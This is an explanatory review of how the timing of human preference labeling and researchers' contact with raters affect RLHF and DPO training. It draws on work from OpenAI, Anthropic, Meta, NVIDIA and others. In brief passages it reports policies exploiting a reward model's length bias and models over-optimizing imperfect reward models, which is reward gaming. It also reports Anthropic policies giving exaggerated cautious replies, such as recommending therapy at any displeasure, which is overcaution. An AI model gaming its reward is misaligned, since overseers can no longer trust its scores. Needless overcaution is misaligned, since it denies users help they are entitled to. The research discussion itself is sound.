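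The released data would allow a better test of freshness. Each comparison has a batch number and the names of the models that wrote the summaries. Researchers could train one reward model on the first 41,914 comparisons, which include no outputs from reinforcement-learned policies, and another on the same number drawn from all the batches, then train policies against each. The test would need no new labels, but it would not completely isolate the effect of freshness, because raters had more practice by the later batches.

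OpenAI also released some of the 2019 labels. Training the same modern model separately on equal-sized samples from each project would show whether the 2020 labels were better overall, but not whether batches, contact, selection or the type of question had improved them.

### An experiment that would settle it

To separate the effect of timing from that of contact, researchers would have to randomly assign raters from one pool to work either online or in batches, and with either close contact or written instructions only, covering all four combinations. The starting model, posts, number of labels, type of question, training settings and dismissal rules would have to be the same in every group. If dismissal rules differed, the effect of selecting raters would look like an effect of contact.

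Here are some invented results, as the percentage of comparisons each group's policy wins against a common baseline:

| | Written instructions only | Close contact |
|---|---|---|
| Online collection | 40% | 48% |
| Batched collection | 42% | 60% |

Contact adds an average of ½[(48 − 40) + (60 − 42)], or 13 points, and batches add an average of ½[(42 − 40) + (60 − 48)], or 7 points. Batches add only 2 points without contact but 12 points with it, so in this example they help mainly by giving researchers and raters time to talk. OpenAI's two projects correspond to the 40% and 60% cells, and no analysis of those two alone could recover the other figures.

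One run per cell would not be enough. In 2019, a model trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000, probably because of chance differences between runs. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, four runs per cell would give the average effect of contact a standard error of 2.5 points. The difference between an effect of 2 points and one of 12 would have a standard error of 5 points, so even that 10-point gap would be only just detectable.

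Each of the 16 runs would also need its own raters and labels, since retraining on the same labels would not show how much groups of raters differ. At 15,000 comparisons per run and two minutes per comparison, the 16 runs would take 8,000 hours of rating. Using small models would limit the computing needed. Reinforcement learning for OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, or one graphics processor running for 320 days.

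The choice of judges could decide the result in advance. If the researchers judge the summaries, the policy trained by the raters they taught has an unfair advantage. If the raters judge, each group will tend to favor its own policy. Instead, new readers could answer factual questions about a post after reading only its summary. This test is close to OpenAI's definition of a good summary, one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who can't read it.

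## How have later teams timed collection and worked with raters?

Later large projects did not run this experiment, but they combined timing and contact in different ways. OpenAI kept in close contact with its raters in its next two language-model projects, but updated the outputs they judged far more in one than in the other. Anthropic updated its models about once a week and mostly let raters decide what counted as helpful. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and worked mainly with the companies that managed the raters.

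### Close contact at OpenAI, with and without fresh outputs

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) extended OpenAI's summarization work to whole novels. A rater needs more than 12 hours to read a novel, so comparing summaries of entire books would have been far too slow. Instead, the model summarized passages of about 600 tokens, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. At each level, raters compared summaries of the same text and read only that text.

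The researchers repeatedly collected comparisons on the current best policy's outputs, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. Fresh comparisons mattered more here because, above the lowest level, the model summarizes its own earlier summaries, so each round of training changes its inputs as well as its outputs. The researchers therefore began with passages and moved up a level once the summaries below looked good enough. Further training on passages generally improved ratings one level up, although they did not measure this systematically.

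The researchers hired many of the same raters as in 2020, paid them by the hour, and often exchanged messages with them on Slack, a workplace chat service. A second rater often gave detailed feedback on a finished task, and the first rater could respond. The response can reveal a good reason for an unusual choice, which an agreement score can't do.

The guidelines also addressed a problem from 2020, when raters tended to prefer longer summaries. Given a 100-token summary and a 200-token one, raters were to treat those lengths as budgets and choose the summary that used its budget better. Wu and colleagues found that length then had no significant effect on quality ratings. Written guidance can apparently change a habit that raters share, though differences between novels and Reddit posts might also have contributed.

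For OpenAI's next project, raters had to judge almost any kind of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained the language model GPT-3 to carry out customers' requests, from brainstorming to classification, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The test had a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging sensitive text and ranking outputs. Candidates also had to write good responses to sensitive prompts, and they said which topics and cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about. As in 2020, the researchers trained the raters, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room.

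InstructGPT relied much less on fresh outputs than the book project did. Most of the comparisons used outputs from supervised models, and some used outputs from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Raters ranked four to nine outputs at a time, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 comparisons. They preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Close contact with raters and mostly supervised outputs were therefore enough for a large improvement, although more on-policy data might have helped further.

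The screened raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that took no screening test and produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. This suggests that screening was not the main source of agreement, though the two groups may have judged different outputs. Agreement among raters also does not show whether they share the researchers' standard.

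The separate group provides better evidence on whether policies learn only the tastes of the raters who later judge them, as critics of the 2020 project had worried. These new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the group left out, so most of what they had learned was common to all the raters.

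The researchers revised the instructions during the project, partly to fix confusing or inconsistent passages. They deliberately had raters put helpfulness first when labeling the reward model's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished policy, because those were what the researchers "really care about". The priorities differed even though the researchers and raters were in close contact throughout.

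### Anthropic's weekly rounds

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked raters to hold open-ended conversations with models that mostly had 52 billion parameters. At each turn, raters chose one of two responses, and the conversation continued from there. They chose the more helpful and honest response when collecting helpfulness data, but for harmlessness data they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response.

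The researchers had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized a policy against one of the models and scored the policy's responses with both. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other. The researchers blamed a shortage of comparisons between very good responses.

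To get such comparisons, Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could and had raters talk to it. They then added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks. They call the method "iterated online" training but acknowledge that their use of "online" is unconventional, since they trained a new model each time instead of continuing with the same one. The method was batched collection with short batches, much like the procedure OpenAI had described as "offline" two years earlier.

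The table shows the three sources of responses. The last column gives the accuracy of a reward model trained on all three, tested on comparisons it had not seen.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best of several responses, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Policies updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

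The accuracy falls as the responses improve, because it is harder to say which of two good responses is better.

Reinforcement learning also tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so Anthropic served several snapshots (saved copies of the model) at once, taken from different points in training and from different rounds. This also let the researchers check whether newer models were better.

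Anthropic relied very little on a KL penalty, which its researchers thought might be unnecessary. The coefficient was 0.001, a fiftieth of the value OpenAI used for its main policies in 2020. New comparisons therefore had to do more to keep the reward model accurate, but this only partly worked. Raters' preferences between snapshots still did not match the reward model's predictions, and distribution shift caused a significant part of the mismatch.

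When collecting harmlessness data, raters had always continued the conversation from the more harmful response, so beyond the first turn the data never showed how to reply thoughtfully to a hostile user. Using newer models alone would not have filled this gap. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues planned to have raters choose the best response in future. They had tried something similar early on, but raters sometimes got confused when asked both to provoke harm and to pick the least harmful reply.

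### How did Anthropic work with its raters?

Anthropic's researchers largely let raters use their own intuitions about "helpful" and "harmful". They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. They also chose raters by how well they wrote. About 20 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, were producing around 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed these people's conversations for sophistication and variety, and kept working with the best of them. They hired others through Upwork in a similar way. They did not filter anyone by agreement.

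Even so, the researchers kept in close contact with about 30 selected raters, writing to them every day on Slack to announce tasks, give guidance and discuss difficult cases. Raters reported bugs and other problems, such as longer conversation times when the model generated many responses and showed only the best. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so slow responses cut raters' earnings, and Anthropic raised the pay.

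The raters also had more written guidance than "use your intuition" suggests. Detailed instructions for the helpfulness task included example responses and explanations of what was wrong with the bad ones. Raters were supposed to never reward false statements and to treat web links with great suspicion, since the model often made links up. They still often preferred responses with links that did not work, so the guidance evidently had a limited effect when nobody regularly checked their choices against it.

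OpenAI used contact with raters mainly to bring their judgments closer to the researchers', while Anthropic used it mainly to keep good raters informed and fairly paid. The agreement figures are consistent with this difference. Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time, which is 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's raters in 2020 scored 0.54 on the pairs that researchers had labeled most often. Part of the gap may come from the task, because two replies in an open-ended conversation can be good in different ways. Bai and colleagues also doubted that agreement was a good measure of a rater's work.

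The method worked despite the low figure. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, even though it had learned only from the raters. Many of the raters' disagreements with the researchers were therefore probably random errors, rather than the result of the raters sharing a different standard.

### Anthropic's controlled test

In their first comparison, Bai and colleagues found that raters preferred the policy from the weekly rounds to one trained only on the two earlier sources of data. But the policy from the weekly rounds had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore ran a fairer test with two policies of 52 billion parameters, both trained only for helpfulness and with identical settings:

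- One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses.
- The other learned from an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources.

Raters then talked to snapshots of both policies and clearly preferred the one trained on the mixture. Neither the number of comparisons nor the training settings can explain this preference. OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 projects had no comparison as well controlled, so this result is the best evidence from these early projects that raters should judge more than just the initial model's outputs.

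The test provides less evidence about when to collect the labels. Both policies learned from datasets that were complete before the runs began. The mixture included outputs of earlier policies, but none from the policy that was learning from it. The weekly rounds had been a way to obtain comparisons of better responses, and the test measured the value of those comparisons. It did not compare weekly rounds with monthly ones or with a single large second batch.

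The mixture was also more varied, combining responses from the initial model, best-of-16 selection and a succession of trained policies, while the other dataset had responses from only one model. Variety could have helped even if the newer responses had been no better. A third run on 44,000 comparisons from several different models, none of them trained on preferences, would help separate the effect of variety from that of better responses. A fourth run without the trained policies' outputs would show whether they were needed, since best-of-16 selection also produces better responses without reinforcement learning.

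The data also differed in other ways related to when it was collected. Bai and colleagues warn that the raters probably got better during the project, and the mixture contained more of their later work. Each policy was also trained partly on prompts from its own set of comparisons, so the two were not trained on the same conversations. During the weekly rounds, Upwork raters could edit a response, and Anthropic then stored a comparison of the edited version with the original. These edits affected less than 10% of the weekly data, or at most about 1,500 of the mixture's 45,000 comparisons, which is probably too few to explain the result.

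The test does not measure the value of contact, because the same researchers had worked with the same pool of raters on both datasets.

### Llama 2's 14 batches

Meta collected data on a similar weekly schedule, but on a far larger scale, for Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023. Raters wrote a prompt, compared two responses and said whether their choice was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model. To limit distribution shift, it gathered comparisons of the latest version's responses before training each new version.

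Meta's batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last. The first seven batches held only 20% of the total, so most of the data came from the later weeks, when the models were better. OpenAI's 2019 schedule had instead required most labels early. Meta's batches grew because it hired more raters and experienced raters worked faster, not because it had found that late labels were more useful.

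Early models often gave one good response and one bad one, but as the models improved, both responses were often good and raters found them harder to tell apart. From batch to batch, the share of "negligibly better or unsure" answers rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" answers fell.

The formula that links scores to choices shows why this makes labels more expensive. If two responses' scores differ by 2 points, raters pick the better one 88% of the time, but if they differ by only 0.4, that falls to 60%. A few raters are usually enough to settle the first case, but a team would need about 90 to be reasonably confident in the second. Meta's reward models also had difficulty with close pairs. The one for helpfulness predicted 81% of raters' choices on helpfulness pairs with a significant difference, but only 55% on those with a negligible one.

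Meta probably slowed this trend by drawing the two responses from different versions of the model, with different amounts of randomness, and by asking raters to write harder prompts as the project went on. The later labels remained useful despite the closer pairs, since the reward models were still improving with more data when collection ended.

Meta trained the third version of its model using only responses that the second had generated and the reward model had selected. The third version did worse in some areas, such as writing rhyming poems, and Meta addressed the problem by adding the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data. These responses were examples for the model to imitate, not human comparisons, but the result is another reason to keep older data when new data arrives.

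Meta says it worked closely with the annotation platforms. It also found that human-written example answers from different platforms and vendors could lead to markedly different model performance.

### Buying comparisons by the week

By 2026, weekly batches had become a standard commercial arrangement. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, in the RLHF textbook, describes a typical contract with six weeks of deliveries. A smaller contract costs about $500,000, and much larger ones can follow very different timelines. The AI developer and the vendor first agree on long instructions that cover priorities and unusual cases. The vendor then delivers comparisons every week. Developers use the first weeks for calibration and expect to throw away a larger share of that data. By the fourth or fifth week, the new data should visibly improve the model.

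These contracts limit a developer's control over timing. Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and developers must book raters for subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks in advance. If a team's next model will be a month late, the team can't always postpone the raters and may have to keep paying for comparisons of outputs from a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on human data they never use in a final model.

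The system also makes communication between researchers and raters less direct. In OpenAI's chat room, a rater could ask a researcher about a confusing comparison. When a vendor manages the raters, the developer has to work out from each delivery what to change and explain it to the vendor, which then instructs the raters. If the developer's training software can't use a new batch quickly, the vendor learns about its problems later, and raters may complete another batch in the meantime.

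Lambert assumes that the best comparisons are on-policy, but uses the term loosely to mean that the outputs come from the current family of models, not necessarily the latest version. Lambert also says the need for such data is not well documented.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest recent public datasets, did not follow this advice. The team, at the chip company NVIDIA, released about 40,000 response pairs with human judgments. The responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. The team then used the judgments to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model that was not among the 17, so the raters had never seen its outputs. Its score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, still rose from 62.4 to 87.0. The result does not show whether comparisons of the model's own outputs would have worked better.

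Contact between the researchers and raters was very distant. Scale AI and Translated, a language-services company, managed more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Each response pair needed three to five judgments, so the average rater contributed only about 20 to 30 to the released data. Researchers can hardly get to know someone's judgment from so few answers, as they could in OpenAI's 2020 project, where the average was roughly 800.

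Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA replaced this familiarity with entry requirements, repeated judgments and filtering. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed work experience as software engineers. For each pair, the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three still differed widely. Agreement among the remaining judgments was 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is very high, partly because the filtering had already removed judgments that disagreed.

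The vendors may also have affected the answers. Scale AI's raters mostly said one response was clearly better, while Translated's more often said the two were close. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI might have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. But Translated handled the non-English prompts, and those prompts may have been easier and produced more similar responses.

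NVIDIA asked raters of code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on these judgments picked the correct program 54.8% of the time on a benchmark where only correctness counts and guessing would score 50%. Wang and colleagues think the mismatch between the instructions and the benchmark may explain the low score, which would mean that written guidelines can change what a reward model learns even when raters never speak to a researcher.

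### What do raters need to know?

Researchers have measured the value of guidelines and tools more directly than the value of conversation. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same raters labeled three similar sets of response pairs, with a different amount of help each time:

| What raters had | Gain in the reward model's average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 points |
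| Guidelines and notes on each task as well | 1.1 points |
| Search engines and advanced language models as well | 3.2 points |

The tools added much more than the guidelines did. Raters may often choose badly because they can't check a fact, and discussing standards won't solve that. But a rater who consults a language model may adopt its opinion, so the gain from the tools might not come entirely from better human judgment. NVIDIA let its raters search the internet but prohibited them from using language models.

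Small projects can still work closely with raters. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters compared long research reports. A calibration step taught them to interpret four criteria the same way, but was not meant to impose one "correct" taste. Raters also had to write down the main reason for each choice, which the researchers used only to check the work, not for training.

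On some questions, researchers have no standard to teach raters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how people want an assistant to use what it remembers about them. Its instructions asked raters which response they would prefer to receive and did not suggest that more personal answers were better. Three days later, ten of the raters judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests that raters disagree with each other on such questions partly because their own judgments are inconsistent. The researchers therefore tested models only on pairs where a rater had called one response much better.

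### What companies don't disclose

Companies still collect human comparisons, even though language models can now make many of the same judgments cheaply. In 2025, Wang and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, either directly or through vendors. Companies also ask ordinary users to choose between two responses in products such as ChatGPT. They sometimes train on the answers and sometimes only use them to compare models. According to Lambert, much of the other paid human work has moved to writing prompts and to tasks at the limit of what models can do.

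Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is not public. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data along with its collection methods. One obstacle is that vendors' default contracts often prohibit buyers from publishing the data.

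## What do controlled comparisons of fresh and fixed data show?

In most controlled comparisons, models learn more from judgments of their own recent outputs than from a fixed dataset. The main exception is a weak starting model, which can learn more from other models' better outputs. Nearly all of these experiments use a scoring model or a language model in place of raters, which makes hundreds of rounds of judging affordable.

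Researchers returned to the question because direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, had made fixed datasets popular again. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, so anyone can download a public dataset and train a model on it. If fixed data worked as well as fresh data, developers would have little reason to keep paying raters as their models changed.

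### How DPO works

For any reward r, the policy that best balances the reward against a KL penalty is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, derive DPO from this formula in three steps:

1. Rearrange the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy: r = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
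2. Put this expression into the loss that normally trains a reward model. That loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the Z(x) terms cancel.
3. Adjust the policy to reduce the new loss.

If y_w is the output the rater preferred and y_l is the one the rater rejected, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1. If training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. The loss falls by the same amount if training halves the probability of the preferred output and cuts that of the rejected one to an eighth of its starting value. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while making preferred outputs less likely, and the lost probability may go to text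 that no rater has seen.

Hu and colleagues also prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that training with losses of this type cannot improve the policy on prompts that the starting model handles badly without making it worse on prompts that the starting model already handles ideally. Some of DPO's weaknesses may therefore come from the loss itself, and fresher data might not fix them.

Online DPO uses the same loss as DPO but replaces the fixed preference pairs with fresh ones. At each step, the current policy generates two outputs for a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair.

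### A language model as the judge

In 2024, Guo and colleagues tested online DPO on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness tasks. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. The judge scored each pair in both orders, because a language model may favor an output because of its position. Offline DPO trained on existing human comparisons for the same tasks.

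Human raters then compared the best online and offline models. On Reddit summaries, they preferred the online model 64% of the time and the offline model 8%, and the rest were ties. The figures were 59% and 20% for helpfulness, and 60% and 4% for harmlessness. The online model also wrote longer answers, which raters often like, but on Reddit summaries it still scored higher than the offline model among outputs of similar length.

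These results do not isolate freshness, because the two versions also had different judges. The offline model learned from people and the online model from PaLM 2-L. When Guo and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with smaller judges on the Reddit task, the online advantage disappeared. Another language model, Gemini Pro, compared the results:

| Judge during online training | Online DPO's win rate against offline DPO |
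|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, the same size as the policy | 36% |
| PaLM 2-S | 47% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82% |

Old human labels were therefore more useful than a weak judge's opinions of fresh outputs.

A less prominent result in the paper is better evidence for fresh labels. Guo and colleagues ran online DPO with a reward model trained beforehand on PaLM 2-L's judgments. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons against a policy trained with PaLM 2-L as the direct judge. Both policies relied on PaLM 2-L's judgments, but only the second had PaLM 2-L judge its new outputs as it changed. However, a reward model reproduces those judgments imperfectly even on familiar outputs, so distribution shift may explain only part of the difference.

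### Which explanations failed?

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same labels for online and offline training. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" model on human comparisons, then replaced the human labels with the model's. They trained the offline policy directly on the relabeled dataset. For the online policy, they trained a smaller preference model on the same dataset and used it to evaluate the policy's new outputs. They used the golden model to evaluate the finished policies, but not to provide new labels during training.

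The policies had 770 million parameters and were trained with IPO, a method similar to DPO. On all four tasks, the online policy reached a higher peak win rate than the offline policy, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The advantage was largest for OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data. More careful tuning of the online policy can't explain its advantage, since the researchers tried only one setting for it and many for the offline policy.

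They then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers a wider range of outputs | Train an offline policy on every pair from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on a chat task |
| The fixed outputs are too poor | Train on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
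| The offline policy is worse at telling good outputs from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy at this with its win rate | Little correlation |
| The loss is at fault | Train the policy to imitate the better output in each pair | The gap remained, except on the chat task |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The first test is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run exactly, but training on them in random order produced a worse policy. A policy seems to learn most from comparisons between outputs it is currently likely to write. A little shuffling did no harm, so the data do not have to be perfectly fresh.

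Coverage still explains part of the gap. When the policy was trained to imitate the better output instead of with the IPO loss, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. The shuffled pairs also came closer to online training with larger policies on two of three tasks. Coverage alone therefore explains the gap poorly for small policies trained with a DPO-style loss, but it may explain it well in other cases.

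Tang and colleagues also found that the preferred outputs in the dataset became less likely during training, most of all in the offline runs, which is the weakness in the worked example above. The offline policies became better at recognizing good outputs but not equally good at writing them. The most reliable way to improve a fixed dataset was to take at least one output in each pair from the starting model, so that the data were on-policy when training began.

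This experiment is a strong argument against running DPO once on a fixed dataset, but a weaker one for collecting more human labels, because the online policy improved without new ones. A team with old comparisons could train a reward model on them and use it to score new outputs, as OpenAI did within each round of its 2020 project.

### How often must the outputs be refreshed?

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) varied how often the model that wrote the outputs was replaced by the latest policy, while keeping the judge the same. Training started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model. A reward model judged answers to ordinary user requests, and a program checked answers to math problems.

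The table gives accuracy on 500 math problems and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares two systems' answers.

| Outputs come from… | Math problems | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| The starting model throughout | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| A copy updated every 100 steps | 58.9% | Unstable in this setup |
| A copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
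| A copy updated every 5 steps | No result reported | 78.7% |
| The current policy at every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |

On both tasks, training with fresh outputs improved the model about twice as much as training with fixed ones. Generating outputs with a copy of the policy updated every 10 steps worked nearly as well as using the current policy every time. This is good evidence that outputs can be a little out of date, but the copy was still updated about 150 times in the 1,500-step AlpacaEval runs. A team collecting human labels in weekly batches gets far fewer updates, and these results don't show whether five or ten would have been enough.

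The math results are important because a program checks the answers, so the policy can't raise its score just by writing more. The reward model did favor length, and the policy exploited this by writing longer and longer answers to user requests. The researchers allowed for length when they chose which saved version of each model to test. Training on user requests alone raised the model's scores from the reward model, which did not measure math skill, but cut its accuracy on the math problems from 47.4% to 35.0%.

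### When do fixed data win?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that whether fresh or fixed data works better depends on the starting model. They trained three models with DPO for two rounds each, using either a fixed set of outputs from other models or the model's own latest outputs. PairRM, a small preference model, chose the better output in every pair, so the judge was the same for both kinds of data. The table shows the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The Zephyr figures marked "about" are calculated from the reported gains.

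| First round, second round | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed, fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed, own outputs | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own outputs, fixed | 36.4% | About 22% | 5.7% |
| Own outputs, own outputs | 44.5% | About 19% | 5.6% |

Llama-3, the strongest of the three, did best with its own outputs in both rounds. Zephyr, which had previously learned only by imitating examples, improved more than twice as much with fixed data as with its own outputs in the first round. In the second round, it improved more with whichever kind of data the first round had not used. Phi-2 changed so little under any treatment that its results are weak evidence either way.

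Sun and colleagues divide training into two stages. A model first needs varied outputs to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality ones to refine what it does. The Zephyr results fit this account. A model can learn what a good answer looks like from another model's good answer, but not from a judge's choice of the less bad of two poor ones.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studied the quality of fixed data more directly. Each prompt was given five answers, ranked by a reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on different pairings of them. When the rejected answer was always the worst of the five, improving the preferred answer raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred answer was always the best, changing the rejected one only moved the win rate between 33.6% and 36.5%. A large quality gap within a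 pair helped mainly because such pairs tended to have a better preferred answer. When the preferred answers were identical, a larger gap added only about one point.

They then mixed in some of the model's own outputs as rejected answers. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% added nothing in either case. Adding a little fresh data to an old dataset can therefore give some of the benefit of fresh data, if the old dataset's preferred answers are good enough.

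This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues' finding that a policy learned little from pairs generated by a much better one. But both outputs in each of those pairs came from the same trained policy, which had moved far from the starting model, and they were probably similar in quality. Pan and colleagues drew their answers from several models and could choose pairs with a clear difference in quality. Tang and colleagues' policies were also about a tenth the size of Pan and colleagues'.

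The next table compares the conditions behind the conflicting results.

| Study and starting model | Source of the fixed outputs | Judge of fresh outputs | When fresh outputs arrived | Which did better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, PaLM 2-XS | Earlier OpenAI and Anthropic models | PaLM 2-L | Every step | Fresh |
| Tang and colleagues, 770 million parameters | Datasets the starting model had learned to imitate | Small preference model | Every step | Fresh |
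| Lanchantin and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B | The starting model | Reward model or answer checker | Every 1 to 100 steps | Fresh |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama-3 8B | Other models | PairRM | Once per round, for two rounds | Fresh |
| Sun and colleagues, Zephyr 7B | Other models | PairRM | Once per round, for two rounds | Fixed first, then fresh |

Model size alone does not explain the pattern, since the smallest policies in the table did better with fresh outputs. A better explanation is that the result depends on whether the fixed dataset has answers that the model can't yet write. Zephyr's dataset had much better answers than its model could write. Two other datasets did not, because Tang and colleagues' starting model had already learned to imitate the outputs in its dataset, and Lanchantin and colleagues' model had written the outputs in its own. This explanation is plausible but untested,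 since no study in the table varied this factor while keeping the others the same.

### Choosing which outputs to compare

Instead of showing raters random pairs of new outputs, developers can choose the pairs that will teach the reward model most. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the raters. They compared four methods:

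- **Offline:** the starting model writes all the outputs, and the reward model and policy train afterwards
- **Periodic:** the latest policy writes the outputs for each new batch of 25,600 comparisons, and both models are then retrained from scratch
- **Online:** both models update after every 64 comparisons
- **Information-directed:** the same as online, but the algorithm chooses which outputs to compare

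For the last method, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. The reward model makes 100 slightly different predictions about each pair, and the algorithm picks the pair whose predictions vary most. If half of the predictions give the first answer a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%, their variance is 0.16, and a rater's choice would be very informative. If all 100 predictions are 50%, the variance is 0. The rater's choice is just as uncertain, but it would add little information because the model already predicts that raters would be split.

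In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 simulated choices to match offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to reach 1,000-fold at a million choices, but they got that figure by extending fitted curves well beyond the data.

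Fresher outputs and better selection don't explain all of the tenfold saving. The online methods also trained the policy on the best and worst of the 16 answers, while the offline method used random pairs. The online methods added a small positive amount to every training signal, too, because earlier online methods had collapsed partway through training. At 20,000 choices, the periodic method had not finished its first batch, so its outputs still came from the starting model, and that comparison can't show how well smaller batches would have worked.

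*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) instead favors pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, and reports equal or better results with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. This is almost the opposite of looking for disagreement between predictions, but the two methods may serve different purposes. Disagreement shows what a reward model has yet to learn, while a pair with a large difference probably includes a very good answer for the policy to learn from.

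Old comparisons can also guide the choice of new ones. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses them to find kinds of output that the data barely cover and encourages the policy to try those. The method outperformed strong alternatives on several benchmarks. But a poor selection rule can waste labels, as Li and Yan proved for methods that keep comparing the wrong outputs.

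None of these results shows how many labels a team would save when paid raters judge new outputs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests its method on existing preference datasets and synthetic data. *ActiveDPO* (2025) trains on newly written answers, but a reward model labels them because fresh human labels would have cost too much. Anthropic's 2022 test used human comparisons, but it gave both policies equal amounts of data, so it did not measure savings.

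### What would change with human raters?

Very frequent updates would be slow with human raters. The 20,000 choices in the DeepMind experiment came in about 313 batches of 64. The typical delay in OpenAI's 2019 project was half an hour. If training paused that long after each batch, the waiting alone would take six and a half days, even with raters available day and night. For 200,000 choices, it would take 65 days. A method that needs fewer labels makes online collection more practical as well as cheaper.

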